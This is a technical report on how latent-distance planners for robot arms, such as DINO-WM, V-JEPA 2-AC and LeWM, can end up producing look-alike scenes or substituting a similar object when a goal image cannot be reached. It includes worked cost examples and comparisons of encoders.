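# Appearance mimicry and object substitution when a visual goal cannot be reached

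## How an agent is told its goal with a picture

In visual goal-reaching, a robot or simulated agent receives a picture of the state it should bring about, instead of an instruction in words, and acts to make its own camera image resemble that picture. In the systems discussed here, a neural network compares the images by turning each into a list of numbers, and two images count as similar when their lists are close together. This works as long as some sequence of actions leads to the pictured state. If none does, perhaps because the object in the picture is gone, the agent can still increase its similarity score, and the best-scoring scene it can reach may only look like the goal, which is called appearance mimicry. Object substitution is a form of appearance mimicry in which another object ends up in the missing one's place.

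### One planning cycle

In a simple example, a robot arm is bolted to a table in view of a camera, with a red mug and a blue bowl in front of it. Someone moves the mug to the far right corner, takes a photograph, puts the mug back in the middle and loads the photograph into the robot's software as its task. This photograph, the goal image, doesn't indicate that the task is to move the mug. It also shows the bowl, the edge of the table, the light from the window and the arm in whatever pose it had at that moment.

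The software first passes the goal image through an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, or latent. It passes the current camera image through the same encoder. The planner then generates a few hundred candidate action sequences, more or less at random, each a short series of small gripper movements. For each candidate, a second network, the world model, predicts the embedding that would follow the first movement, then uses that prediction to predict the next, and so on to the last movement, without generating any images. The planner measures how far each final prediction is from the goal's embedding and keeps the sequence with the smallest distance. It sends the first movement or the first few to the arm, takes a new camera image and starts over. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), a survey, describes the same loop in an architecture that Yann LeCun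 proposed in 2022, in which a world model predicts what will happen, a cost module scores each predicted future, and a planner executes only the first step of the one with the best score.

In symbols, the planner looks for the action sequence a that minimises

C(a) = ||z_H(a) − z_g||²

where z_g is the embedding of the goal image and z_H(a) is the predicted embedding after H steps of a. To compute it, subtract one list from the other entry by entry, square the differences and add them up. A planner of this kind is a latent-distance planner. The formula has no term for the mug; the mug matters only as far as moving it changes the numbers. Only the last predicted embedding enters the sum, too, so a plan that knocks the bowl over and sets it upright again costs no more than a tidy one.

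There are too many possible action sequences to try them all, so planners usually use the cross-entropy method. It samples a batch of sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, scores them with the world model, then shifts and narrows the distribution to fit the best few before sampling again. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) sampled 300 sequences a round for one task, kept the best 30 and ran 30 rounds, for a total of 9,000 simulated sequences per plan. They note that the method is not guaranteed to find the best plan.

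### Three planners that recur

Three systems built on this loop come up repeatedly in this report. They differ mainly in the encoder, and so in what the distance is measured between.

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses a pretrained encoder, DINOv2, which learned general visual features from well over a hundred million images. It keeps the encoder's weights fixed and trains only the world model, on recordings from each environment. DINOv2 produces patch features, one vector for each small square of the image, roughly two hundred vectors in all. The planner compares the predicted scene with the goal square by square, so it compares the top-left vector of one with the top-left vector of the other.

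All the tests of DINO-WM were in simulation. The most relevant here is Push-T, a flat puzzle in which a round pusher slides a T-shaped block into a target position. DINO-WM solved 90% of 50 Push-T trials, 98% of trials in a maze and 92% of trials in which an arm had to reach a pose. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the patch features with a pooled feature from the same family of encoders, a single vector that summarizes the whole image, success on Push-T dropped to 44%. They suspect that the single vector loses spatial detail. Every system they tested struggled with block shapes that were absent from the world model's training data, and DINO-WM succeeded in 34% of those trials.

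V-JEPA 2-AC applied the method to real robot arms. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained the encoder at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video, by hiding parts of each clip and training the network to predict the embeddings of the hidden parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a world model on under 62 hours of recordings of a Franka arm, a common research robot. Each image's embedding is a 16 by 16 grid with 1,408 numbers in each square, or about 360,000 in total. The system measures distance from the goal by adding up absolute differences between embeddings instead of squared ones. An entry that is off by 4 counts as much as sixteen entries that are off by 1 when differences are squared, but only as much as four when they are absolute, so the two measures can disagree about which of two imperfect scenes is closer to the goal.

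Assran and colleagues ran the planner in two labs absent from the training recordings, with ten trials per task in each lab. The arm reached a pictured position every time. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and it picked up and placed the cup in 80% and the box in 65%. Octo, a policy that maps images directly to actions and that the team had tuned to accept goal images, succeeded in 15% of pick-and-place trials with the cup and 10% with the box. However, V-JEPA 2-AC had help on the pick-and-place tasks from three pictures, which it received in turn (object in the gripper, object near its destination, object in place) on a fixed timetable of four, ten and four steps.

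A larger successor uses no intermediate pictures. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained world models of up to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot and gave the planner a single photograph of the final state. On a real Franka arm, their largest model grasped the object in 67% of trials, lifted it in 50% and completed pick-and-place in 27%. The last figure is not directly comparable with its predecessor's 80%, because a planner given only one picture has to find the whole route by itself. The experiments also suggest an advantage of pictures over words. π0.5, a robot model that takes text instructions, did better at pick-and-place (53%) but never completed the lifting task. Zholus and colleagues guess that verbs like "lift" are too rare in its training data, a problem that a planner avoids when its goal is a photograph.

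These success rates are middling for goals that the arm can reach, and the distance is not the only cause. On a different set of robot-arm tasks, *Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports 35.2% for a planner on V-JEPA 2.1, the newer version of Meta's encoder, against 86.1% for a design that organises its predictions around objects. Replacing only the predictor, while keeping the same patch features and goal distance, raised the 35.2% to 58.3%, so wrong predictions caused a good part of the failures. When such a planner goes astray on an impossible goal, it may therefore have aimed at a look-alike, or it may have mispredicted what its actions would do.

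LeWorldModel, or LeWM, is a small model with 15 million parameters, which Maes and colleagues could train on a single graphics card in a few hours. They trained the encoder and world model together from scratch, using pixels, separately for each environment. This kind of training risks collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same embedding because that is the easiest way to make embeddings predictable. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents DINO-WM and LeWM as the two prominent ways to avoid collapse. DINO-WM uses pretrained features that are already varied, while LeWM adds a second term to its training objective that pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in all directions. LeWM represents each image as one vector of 192 numbers, and its cost is the squared distance given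 above. Hu and colleagues also warn that this sort of cost may not reflect how close an outcome is to the goal of the task, a concern that applies even when no object is missing from the table.

Maes and colleagues found that LeWM beat DINO-WM on Push-T and on a two-jointed reaching arm, did slightly worse at moving a cube in three dimensions, and lost on a simple two-room navigation task. LeWM planned in under a second, up to 48 times faster. Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing the Latent State*, reran the published Push-T model and got the reported 96% on the original set of episodes, but 85% to 87% on other sets, which is probably the fairer figure.

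Both figures are for nearby goals, 25 simulator steps from the start, and success falls quickly beyond that. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by Caselli and colleagues in which LeWM's planner succeeded on Push-T 94.0% of the time at 25 steps, 52.7% at 50 and 18.0% at 75. In the paper's own tests, with goals 100 to 150 steps away, the planner's success rate averaged 26.6% over four tasks.

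### Goals that cannot be met

A scene is attainable if the agent can bring it about from its present situation. A goal is infeasible if its picture shows a scene that is not attainable. Feasibility therefore depends on both the picture and the agent's situation. The same photograph of the mug in the corner sets a feasible goal at nine o'clock and an infeasible one at ten, after a colleague has taken the mug to the kitchen.

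Taken literally, the definition would make nearly every real photograph an infeasible goal, because the light will have changed since someone took it. Benchmarks therefore set a tolerance on the things that matter. On Push-T, a run succeeds if the block ends within 20 units of its target, in an arena 512 units wide, and within 20 degrees of the right angle. The experimenters can check this because they can read the block's true position from the simulator, but the planner has only the distance between embeddings.

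A goal picture can fail in four ways. The mug may have been removed since the photograph was taken. It may still be there but stuck to the table or on a shelf beyond the arm's range, in which case the camera image still contains a real mug in the wrong place, and anything the arm arranges in the corner will be a second mug-like thing in view. The picture may show an arrangement that physics rules out, such as a mug hovering above the table or two solid objects in the same spot, as an edited photograph easily can. Or it may contain things that were never in the scene, because it comes from another kitchen or from an image generator. Zhou and colleagues found that the frames in a video-generating model's plans looked realistic but were physically implausible, with large changes inside a single time step, so a generated goal may well fail in both the third and fourth ways.

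A goal that is reachable but too far away for the planner's search can look the same from outside as an impossible one. Liu and colleagues show this with a toy problem in which every prediction is exact and every search finds the true optimum. The agent sits on a curve of points (s, s²) and has to get to s = 2. Each action moves it forward by at most 1/8, and the planner looks five actions ahead. At s = −1 the squared distance to the goal is 18. Five full steps forward increase it to about 20.5, because the curve dips away from the goal before it climbs towards it. Standing still therefore scores better every time the agent replans, even though 24 full steps would reach the goal. With a similarly short search on distant Push-T goals, Liu and colleagues counted 125 failures, and in 100 of them almost nothing was moving by the end. So when an arm stops short of the goal in its photograph, the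 goal may still be reachable.

The success rates above do not directly measure how agents handle infeasible goals, and most of these experiments use reachable goals by design. Maes and colleagues take the goal from a later step of the same recording as the start, specifically so that it is reachable. Zhou and colleagues sample their Push-T targets so that 25 steps are enough to reach them. Zholus and colleagues stage each goal photograph with the robot itself, running the arm through a preset motion and placing the object by hand where the gripper can grasp it. These choices are sensible for measuring skill, but they mean that a correct plan always exists.

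The planning loop works the same way when the goal cannot be reached. The cost is zero when the predicted embedding equals that of the goal and positive otherwise, and no value means "impossible". A large value would not stop the search, because the cross-entropy method uses costs only to sort the candidates. Adding a million to every cost would leave the same 30 sequences surviving each round. A nonzero final cost does not show that the goal is unreachable, because even a good plan for a feasible goal has one. Zholus and colleagues estimate that the prediction error of their world models on real-robot recordings levels off at about 0.2, however much computing power goes into training under the present recipe and data. With the mug in the kitchen, the planner therefore still ranks the remaining scenes, which include the untouched table, the arm in the pose it had in the photograph, and the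 blue bowl in the far right corner.

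## Which scene scores best when the goal is out of reach

With the red mug in the kitchen, a planner could end up with an odd scene simply because its world model mispredicted what the arm would do. To see what the goal distance does by itself, suppose that the world model makes no mistakes. Its prediction for each action sequence is then the embedding of the scene which that sequence really produces, so choosing the cheapest sequence amounts to choosing the attainable scene that lies nearest to the goal in embedding space. In symbols, the planner looks for the scene s that minimises

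||E(s) − z_g||², where s ranges over the attainable scenes

and E is the encoder. If the pictured scene is attainable, the minimum is zero. Otherwise the distance that remains at the minimum is the residual distance, and the planner heads for whichever scene achieves it, whether or not the right mug is in it.

Control engineers deliberately build the same behaviour into factory equipment. If an operator enters a setpoint that the plant cannot hold, such as a temperature and a flow rate, one family of controllers settles at the closest steady state that the plant can hold. For example, if the operator wants 90 degrees and the boiler can only reach 85, it settles at 85. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) defines "closest" as the smallest weighted sum of squared differences from the requested state and inputs.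 The tutorial *Model predictive control for tracking using artificial references* (2024) explains that the controller steers towards a substitute setpoint that the plant can hold, with a penalty on how far the substitute is from the request.

That is a sensible compromise because the sum is made of temperatures and flow rates, so a small error in it means the plant is close to its targets. Closeness between embeddings doesn't guarantee a similar result. If the red mug is still on the table, the attainable scene nearest to "red mug in the far corner" could be that mug a little short of the corner, but if the red mug isn't there, the nearest scene could be a blue mug in the corner.

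### Evidence that the distance itself can mislead

In simulation, researchers can make the assumption of perfect predictions true. You, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, replaced LeWM's predictor with a copy of the simulator, ran every candidate action sequence in it, and encoded the last frame. In a task where a dot has to pass through a doorway into the next room, with the goal 75 steps away, the planner succeeded in 24% of trials with its learned predictor and 19% with the simulator. When they kept the simulator but measured distance along chains of neighbouring training embeddings instead of in a straight line, success rose to 100%. On Push-T at 50 steps, exact predictions helped (43% to 58%), but the new distance helped more, bringing success to 84%. These numbers come from 100 start–goal pairs and a single random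 seed, though the gaps are large. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, likewise concludes that a model which predicts well can still plan badly.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, show that the planner can be drawn to a spot that looks like the goal but is across the wall from it. In a similar two-room task, they placed a ball at every permitted position, rendered each picture and measured its distance from the goal picture, without using predictions. The distance was often a good guide near the goal, but farther away it could favour these similar-looking spots. The planner solved 21 of 25 cases when the ball started in the goal's room and 6 of 25 when it started in the other room. After they trained a small network to reshape the distance, without changing the world model, the planner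 solved 25 and 24 respectively.

A ball sitting on the wrong side of a wall is a mild case of appearance mimicry, although the goals in both papers were reachable.

When a goal is out of reach, mimicry can happen only if the look-alike scores better than doing nothing, since the arm can almost always do nothing. The search must also be able to find the actions that produce the look-alike. Whether the look-alike scores better can mostly be worked out with arithmetic.

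### A worked example with two mugs

All the numbers in this example are invented. A blue mug replaces the blue bowl on the table. The encoder divides the image into 256 patches, as in Mylonas and Spyropoulos's planner, and the cost is the sum of the differences between corresponding patches of the scene and the goal. Their planner averages the differences instead, which divides every cost by the same number and so doesn't change the ranking. In the goal photograph, the red mug covers 6 patches at spot A. In the scene, the red mug is gone and the blue mug covers 6 patches at spot B. A patch of mug differs from a patch of bare table by 1.0, but a patch of red mug differs from the matching patch of blue mug by only 0.3, because the two mugs have the same shape. The arm starts in the pose it has in the photograph and returns to it at the end of every plan, so it adds nothing to the final cost.

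Suppose first that the photograph shows the red mug alone. If the arm does nothing, the 6 patches at A wrongly show table and the 6 at B wrongly show a mug, for a total mismatch of 12. Taking the blue mug out of view fixes B and leaves a mismatch of 6. Moving it to A also fixes B, and reduces the mismatch at A to 6 × 0.3 = 1.8. The planner should therefore put the blue mug at A, where the red one belongs.

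Now suppose the photograph shows both mugs, the red one at A and the blue one at B. Doing nothing leaves a mismatch of 6, all of it at A. Moving the blue mug to A reduces the mismatch there to 1.8 but creates a new mismatch of 6 at B, for a total of 7.8, so doing nothing now scores best.

| Final scene | Photograph shows the red mug only | Photograph shows both mugs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing moved | 12 | 6 |
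| Blue mug taken out of view | 6 | 12 |
| Blue mug moved to A | 1.8 | 7.8 |

Both cases have the same mugs, table and missing object. They differ in whether the blue mug's absence from B worsens the score. Using another object as a stand-in improves the score when nothing in the goal picture requires that object to stay where it was.

In the second case, a closer resemblance would not make the substitution score better than leaving the object in place. Filling A reduces the mismatch by 6 × (1.0 − 0.3) = 4.2, but emptying B adds 6, for a net increase of 1.8. If the stand-in were a perfect copy of the missing mug, filling A would reduce the mismatch by 6 and the two scenes would tie. Moving an object out of its pictured place cannot reduce the total mismatch as long as the object covers the same number of patches in both places and contrasts equally with the table in both.

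Liu and colleagues give a formula for this sort of reversal. Take two possible outcomes with embeddings p and p′, and change the goal embedding from q to q′. With squared distances, the cost of p minus the cost of p′ goes up by

2(p − p′) · (q − q′)

where the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. The product is nonzero only in entries where the outcomes differ from each other and the goals differ too. Here the outcomes (blue mug moved, blue mug left alone) differ at A and B, and the two photographs differ only at B. If the 1.0 per patch is a squared difference, the formula gives 2 × 6 × 1.0 = 12. That matches the table, where moving the mug goes from 10.2 cheaper than doing nothing to 1.8 dearer. It follows that irrelevant differences in the photograph, such as a poster on the wall behind the table, do not affect the choice if each patch depends only on its own part of the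 image. They add the same amount to every cost.

The break-even rule has several exceptions. One is when a second blue mug is in a drawer, outside the camera's view. With both mugs in the photograph, doing nothing still has a cost of 6, but putting the spare mug at A has a cost of only 1.8, because no visible object has to move. Perspective can also create an exception. If B is far from the camera and the blue mug covers only 3 patches there, against 6 at A, then moving it to A has a cost of 1.8 + 3 = 4.8, which is lower than the cost of doing nothing.

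Or somebody may have moved the blue mug since the photograph, which shows it at a third spot, C. Doing nothing then scores 18, where lower is better. The best move is to put the mug back at C, which scores 6, compared with 7.8 for putting it at A. But if the arm can't reach C, the best move is to put the mug at A. The planner then uses the mug as a stand-in even though the photograph shows where the mug should be.

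The substitution in the first photograph is also less secure than a cost of 1.8 suggests. Suppose each mug is two patches wide and three high, and the arm puts the blue one down one patch too far to the right. One column that should show the red mug now shows table, one that should show table now shows the blue mug, and only the middle column overlaps. The cost is 3 + 3 + 0.9 = 6.9, which is worse than clearing the blue mug away but better than leaving it at B. However, the stand-in need not look much like the missing object. An object that differs from the red mug by 1.5 per patch, more than the bare table does, would have a cost of 9 at A. Clearing it away would be better, at 6, but if the arm cannot take it out of view, A is still better than B.

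### Pooled features, a covered lens and the arm

The results change if the encoder averages all the patches into a single pooled feature that ignores position. Bringing a stand-in into view can then reduce the distance, but its position makes no difference, because moving it only reorders the patches being averaged. When the photograph shows only the red mug, the scene already has the right number of mugs, so the distance is 6 × 0.3 / 256, or about 0.007, wherever the blue mug stands. Removing the blue mug raises the distance to 6/256, or about 0.023. When the photograph shows both mugs, the distance starts at 0.023, and bringing another blue mug into view lowers it to 0.007, wherever the arm puts it.

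Real pooled features may retain some information about position. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) describes image classifiers that keep an object's absolute position even after averaging over the whole image, because different entries of the averaged vector respond to different places. Moving the mug would then slightly increase or decrease the distance.

The arm could also cover the lens. In the red-only case, this would hide the 12 patches that don't match the goal but also replace the 244 that do. Under the patch-by-patch cost, each of the 256 patches would then differ from the goal by some amount v, for a total of 256v. Covering the lens beats doing nothing if v is below 12/256, about 0.047, in the red-only case, or below 0.023 in the two-mug case. It beats a well-placed stand-in only if v is below 0.007. Even the highest of these thresholds requires a dark, featureless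 view to resemble an ordinary patch of table about twenty times more closely than a mug does, which seems unlikely for an encoder that separates mugs from tables at all.

Holding the gripper over A is a smaller intervention, and whether it helps depends mostly on the rest of the arm. Suppose the gripper looks slightly more like a mug than the table does, differing from the mug by 0.6 per patch where the table differs by 1.0. Covering A with the gripper then reduces the distance by 6 × 0.4 = 2.4. But if the arm covers 20 patches in its pictured pose, moving it exposes 20 patches of table where the photograph shows arm, and covers another 14 around A where the photograph shows table. At 1.0 each, these patches add 34 to the distance, far more than the 2.4 removed. Covering A lowers the total only if the encoder gives the arm's pose very little weight. Distances between raw pixels give it a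 lot of weight, since large objects such as the robot arm dominate them, as You and colleagues note.

The comparison reverses if the photograph shows the arm beside A, perhaps because someone took it just after the robot let go of the red mug. Leaving the arm in its resting pose then adds 40 to the mismatch in this example, so the total mismatch from doing nothing is 52 instead of 12. Moving the empty gripper to A removes the 40, because the arm is then posed exactly as in the photograph, even though the mug is missing.

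### Whether the search finds the look-alike

A low final cost helps the planner only if some of its candidate plans reach it. In the red-only case, with the arm's pictured pose well away from both mugs, the cost starts at 12. It rises to 46 when the gripper is over the blue mug: 6 for the empty spot at A, 20 for the table that the arm has exposed, and 20 for the patches it now covers, including those at B. With the blue mug exactly at A and the arm still next to it, the cost is about 42. It falls to 1.8 only after the arm returns to its pictured pose. A plan that ends before the arm returns therefore scores worse than doing nothing, even if it has put the blue mug in exactly the right place.

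A small pusher that slides the blue mug along the table from B to A avoids most of this problem, but the cost stays at about 12 until the mug begins to overlap A. Until then, the mug covers 6 patches that should show table, and A is still empty. The cross-entropy method can improve its candidates only if some score better than others, and a mug halfway to A scores no better than one that hasn't moved. Substitution is therefore easier to find when the stand-in starts close to the empty spot, or when a single plan is long enough to move it all the way there.

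*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tested reachable goals on a real robot arm. It gave the V-JEPA 2-AC planner one photograph of the final state and had it pick up an object and put it somewhere else. The planner failed in all 50 trials with a cup and all 50 with a box, although each round of its search tried 2,400 candidates. When the experimenters added a picture of the gripper at the object, the same planner succeeded in 80% of trials with each object. Its predictions were evidently good enough, but it had no way past the part of the task where the distance to the goal increases. Given only the final photograph, a planner that first searches over coarse moves and then aims at the first intermediate embedding succeeded in 70% of trials with the cup and 60% with the box.

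Moving the blue mug to A is a pick-and-place task, so a planner that cannot put the right mug there from one photograph probably cannot put the wrong one there either. If such a planner leaves the blue mug alone, that doesn't show that its distance measure favours doing so. Object substitution could also become more common as planners improve, since whatever helps the arm through the poorly scoring middle of a real task should help it through the middle of a substitution. Zholus and colleagues' largest model completed some pick-and-place trials from a single picture, so it may already be able to substitute objects occasionally. This is an inference from feasible tasks, but I don't see what would make a substitution harder to execute than the intended move.

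More search does little to help the planner reach distant goals. When You and colleagues gave LeWM's planner four times as many candidates on its most distant goals, success rose by at most 3.2 percentage points. Liu and colleagues found that two rounds of search towards a nearby intermediate target did better than thirty rounds towards the final goal on all four of their tasks. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) also reports that nearby subgoals, taken from an expert's demonstration, helped more than replanning did. Splitting the route into stages isn't enough by itself, though. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Caselli, Massafra and colleagues added a simple upper level to LeWM's planner, and its success on goals 50 steps away was 14% lower than the original's.

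### Where the patch count is too simple

The example treats each patch's vector as a description of its own small square of the image. But encoders such as DINOv2 are transformers, in which every patch's vector depends on all the others, so removing a mug at A can also change the vectors for bare table on the other side of the image. In the largest DINOv2 model, some patch vectors contain little information about their own square. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) found that a simple classifier could identify the subject of a whole picture much more accurately from one of these vectors than from an ordinary one. The paper suggests that the network reuses patches with redundant content, such as plain background, to store information about the whole image. It proposes giving the network a few spare vectors for this purpose and discarding them at the end.

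Such patches can change the ranking. Suppose that 10 of the 256 patches carry a rough summary of the scene. This summary is the same for one mug of either colour in either place, but differs by 0.8 per patch for an empty table. In the red-only case, doing nothing still scores 12 and substitution still scores 1.8 (lower is better), since the scene contains one mug either way. Taking the blue mug out of view now scores 6 + 8 = 14, worse than doing nothing, because the summary patches add 8 for the empty table.

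Patch vectors also carry information about the patch's position in the image. *DINO-KNN* (2026) reports that in DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, patches from similar locations can match even when their content differs. This matters less for a planner than for software that searches an image for matching patches. The planner only compares patches at the same position, so any part of the vector that depends only on position cancels in the subtraction.

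Finally, real distances don't keep adding up as they do in the example, where two misplaced mugs add twice as much distance as one, and a covered lens adds 256 times as much as a single covered patch. In LeWM, You and colleagues found that the distance grows only over a short range and then levels off. If that also holds for large changes in appearance, a covered lens or an arm far out of its pictured pose would add much less distance than the patch count suggests, and the ceiling of 0.047 per patch for a covered lens would be too strict.

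## What different encoders keep and lose

The example with two mugs used an illustrative difference of 0.3 between a patch of red mug and a patch of blue mug. In a real system, this difference depends on how the encoder was trained and could be zero. If two scenes have the same embedding, any cost computed from embeddings is the same for both, however good the world model and the search are.

A look-alike can differ from the pictured scene in several ways. It may contain another kind of object, such as a bowl instead of a mug, or the right kind in the wrong colour. The right mug may be a little to one side or too far back. The scene may also have the right parts in the wrong combination, with a blue mug and a red bowl where the photograph shows a red mug and a blue bowl. The embedding has to record which colour goes with which object to tell those two scenes apart, which is called attribute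 binding. The look-alike may also contain a different mug of the same make and colour. No encoder can detect that from a single image, because both mugs would produce the same picture.

Researchers often check for such information with a probe, a small network trained to predict one property, such as the mug's position, from the embedding. If the probe can recover the property, the property is called decodable. A property absent from the embedding cannot affect the distance, and even a decodable property sometimes has little effect on it.

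### Raw pixels and reconstruction

Raw pixels keep everything the camera records, but the distance between two raw images depends only on the colours at each point. A red box with roughly the right outline can therefore be closer to the red mug than a blue mug of the same model is.

An autoencoder compresses the image into fewer numbers and learns by rebuilding the image from them. Training usually minimizes the average error per pixel, so a mug that covers 1% of the image makes up only about 1% of that average's pixels. If the encoder has too few numbers for everything, leaving out a small object adds less error than leaving out the table. The results of Zhou and colleagues are at least compatible with this. DreamerV3, a world model that learns its features partly by reconstruction, did as well as DINO-WM at navigating a maze and getting past a wall, but solved 30% of Push-T trials compared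 with DINO-WM's 90%. The two systems also make predictions in different ways, so the encoder may not be responsible for the difference.

*Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Kording, 2025) tested more directly whether encoders represent objects, by checking whether the vectors of two image patches show that both belong to the same object. The vectors reliably carried this information in DINO, in CLIP (an encoder trained on captioned pictures) and in ordinary image classifiers. The signal was markedly weaker in masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in the missing pixels of partly hidden images. A network can often guess those pixels from the colours and textures around the gap, so it may have less need to represent whole objects.

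### Earlier evidence from image classifiers

The idea that networks can confuse images people easily tell apart predates latent planning. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and classifiers pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People mostly identified the animal by its shape, while the networks mostly relied on texture. Later models rely more on shape. A 22-billion-parameter vision transformer that Google researchers described in 2023 chose the shape in 87% of such conflicts. Texture bias alone is therefore a weak reason to expect a planner using a current encoder to substitute an object with the right texture but the wrong shape.

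Model metamers, a more extreme case, are different images that produce nearly the same activity in a chosen layer of a network. Jenelle Feather and colleagues made them in 2023 by adjusting noise until the network's response matched its response to a natural picture. People often could not recognise the metamers matched at a late layer. A metamer of a goal image would be at almost zero distance from the goal while showing nothing like a mug. But a robot arm can only rearrange the things on the table, and probably no arrangement of them is a metamer, so these experiments are weak evidence about which scenes a planner would produce.

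### DINOv2, patch by patch and pooled

DINOv2 is trained partly to produce matching outputs for different crops of the same picture, with the crops' colours altered at random. This favours features that indicate what is in the picture whatever its colour, which are useful for recognising mugs but less useful for telling a red mug from a blue one. The network is also trained to predict the features of hidden patches, so each patch vector has to contain information about its own part of the image. Zhou and colleagues chose DINOv2 partly because it does well at estimating depth, but a single camera image may not be enough to tell a small mug nearby from a large one farther away.

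The drop on Push-T from patch features to a pooled feature was part of a wider comparison, in which Zhou and colleagues trained world models on four encoders, with these success rates:

| Encoder | Maze | Wall | Reach | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, patch features | 98% | 96% | 92% | 90% |
| DINO, pooled | 96% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| R3M, pooled | 94% | 34% | 40% | 42% |
| ResNet-18, pooled | 98% | 12% | 6% | 20% |

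The encoders perform about equally well in the maze, where the dynamics are simple, but very differently where position has to be precise. This is consistent with the idea that pooling may lose spatial detail. But a pooled feature also gives the world model less information to predict from, so worse predictions may cause part of the gap.

Patch features have limited precision too. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, found that planners using DINOv2 features did consistently better when they also received readings of the robot's position. Without these readings, a simulated arm came close to its goal and then oscillated around it, because small movements barely changed the embedding.

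Patch features may also separate two mugs less well than a mug and a bowl. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) reports that the signal that two patches belong to the same object weakens as the patches get farther apart, and separates two objects of the same class less reliably than objects of different classes. This is a preprint by one independent researcher. It also concerns patches within a single image, whereas a planner compares two images and would need to know whether the mug in one is the mug in the other.

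DINOv2 also keeps things that the task doesn't need. In Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, DINO-WM's success in a maze fell by 10% to 40% of its original level when the background changed, although the maze itself worked as before. The paper's remedy trains a further encoder on top, using a bisimulation metric. This treats two states as close if they earn similar rewards and lead to similar states:

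d(s, s′) = |r(s) − r(s′)| + γ · W(s, s′)

where r is the reward, W measures how far apart the states that follow are, and γ is a number below 1. Toso and colleagues dropped the reward term, because the planner's training data contain no rewards. The new encoder kept the maze planner's average performance under changed backgrounds at its original level.

But this remedy could make object substitution more likely. A red mug and a blue mug of the same model move in the same way when pushed, so without the reward term, the metric doesn't require the encoder to represent them differently. Toso and colleagues changed backgrounds and added moving dots, but didn't test whether the encoder still distinguished objects by colour.

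### CLIP and SigLIP

CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together, so that each picture's embedding is close to that of its own caption and far from those of the other captions in the batch. Most of those other captions describe something different. To pick out "a red mug and a blue bowl" among captions about dogs and beaches, the encoders only need to detect a mug, a bowl, red and blue. The batch rarely also contains "a blue mug and a red bowl", so training does little to reward attribute binding, which is tracking which attribute belongs to which object.

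In 2022 Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words* by asking models to choose between a correct caption and one with the attributes swapped. CLIP did only modestly better than guessing. Training it with swapped captions as wrong answers improved its results, which supports the explanation above.

That test compares pictures with text, while a planner with a goal image compares pictures with pictures. In 2025 Darina Koishigarina and colleagues reported that the binding information is present in both CLIP's image embeddings and its text embeddings, but is lost when the two are compared. CLIP's poor results are therefore more concerning for goals given as sentences than for goals given as photographs. SigLIP scores each picture-caption pair separately instead of ranking all the captions in a batch. But it still learns from whole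 captions that are mostly unrelated to each other, so the same argument should apply to it.

### V-JEPA 2

V-JEPA 2 is trained to predict the embeddings of hidden parts of a video, and training also shapes those embeddings. The encoder can therefore drop a detail from both the prediction and the target without penalty. The details most at risk are those that the visible part of the clip doesn't reveal, perhaps including the print on a mug that is hidden throughout. It is hard to deduce from the objective alone how this training affects colour and attribute binding.

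Terver and colleagues compared V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 with DINOv2 and DINOv3, using encoders of the same size, and planning worked clearly better with the DINO encoders. They suggest that DINO separates objects more sharply, so that moving one object changes only a few patches, while V-JEPA spreads information about an object over patches that it shares with its neighbours. If so, a scene with a slightly misplaced or differently shaped object might be hard to distinguish from the goal in V-JEPA's embedding. This is a conjecture, because the experiment measured planning success, not how well the embeddings separate objects. The V-JEPA encoders, which were trained on video, also received each frame as a two-frame clip of the same image, so their input contained no motion.

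The advantage is less consistent when whole systems are compared. In the same paper, a retrained V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 33% of trials at placing objects in a simulated kitchen, against 22% for DINO-WM. At reaching, it succeeded in 16%, against 19% for DINO-WM. The margins of error are about 7 points or more, and the two systems use different predictors.

### How LeWM loses the objects on SLIM

LeWM's encoder, which starts without pretrained features, can lose nearly everything the planner needs, as Strohm, Wagner and colleagues show in *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026).

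Their benchmark, SLIM, is a flat pushing game like Push-T, but with several small objects instead of one large block. Every scene has two coloured zones. In the easy tier, the pusher only has to reach the right zone. In the other tiers, it has to push a particular object into the zone, either in a straight line (medium), with a sideways correction (hard), or a long way across the arena (very hard). The planner receives a picture of the finished state.

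LeWM succeeded in 98% of trials on Push-T and in 3 of 1,200 on SLIM, over three training runs. A hand-written controller with access to the true positions solved every easy, medium and hard SLIM scene and 28% of the very hard ones, so LeWM's low success rate there is not due to the scenes being unsolvable.

Probes showed that the problem was in the encoder. In an arena 512 pixels wide, the best position estimates from the embedding were off by an average of 163 pixels for the pusher and 168 for the objects. Always guessing the average position gives an error of about 165. Predictions ten steps ahead were about as bad as assuming that the embedding never changes. The scores of 1,000 random plans varied by only about 0.1%, so the search had almost no basis for choosing among them.

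LeWM's training objective allows this. It has two terms:

||ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}||² + λ · SIGReg(z)

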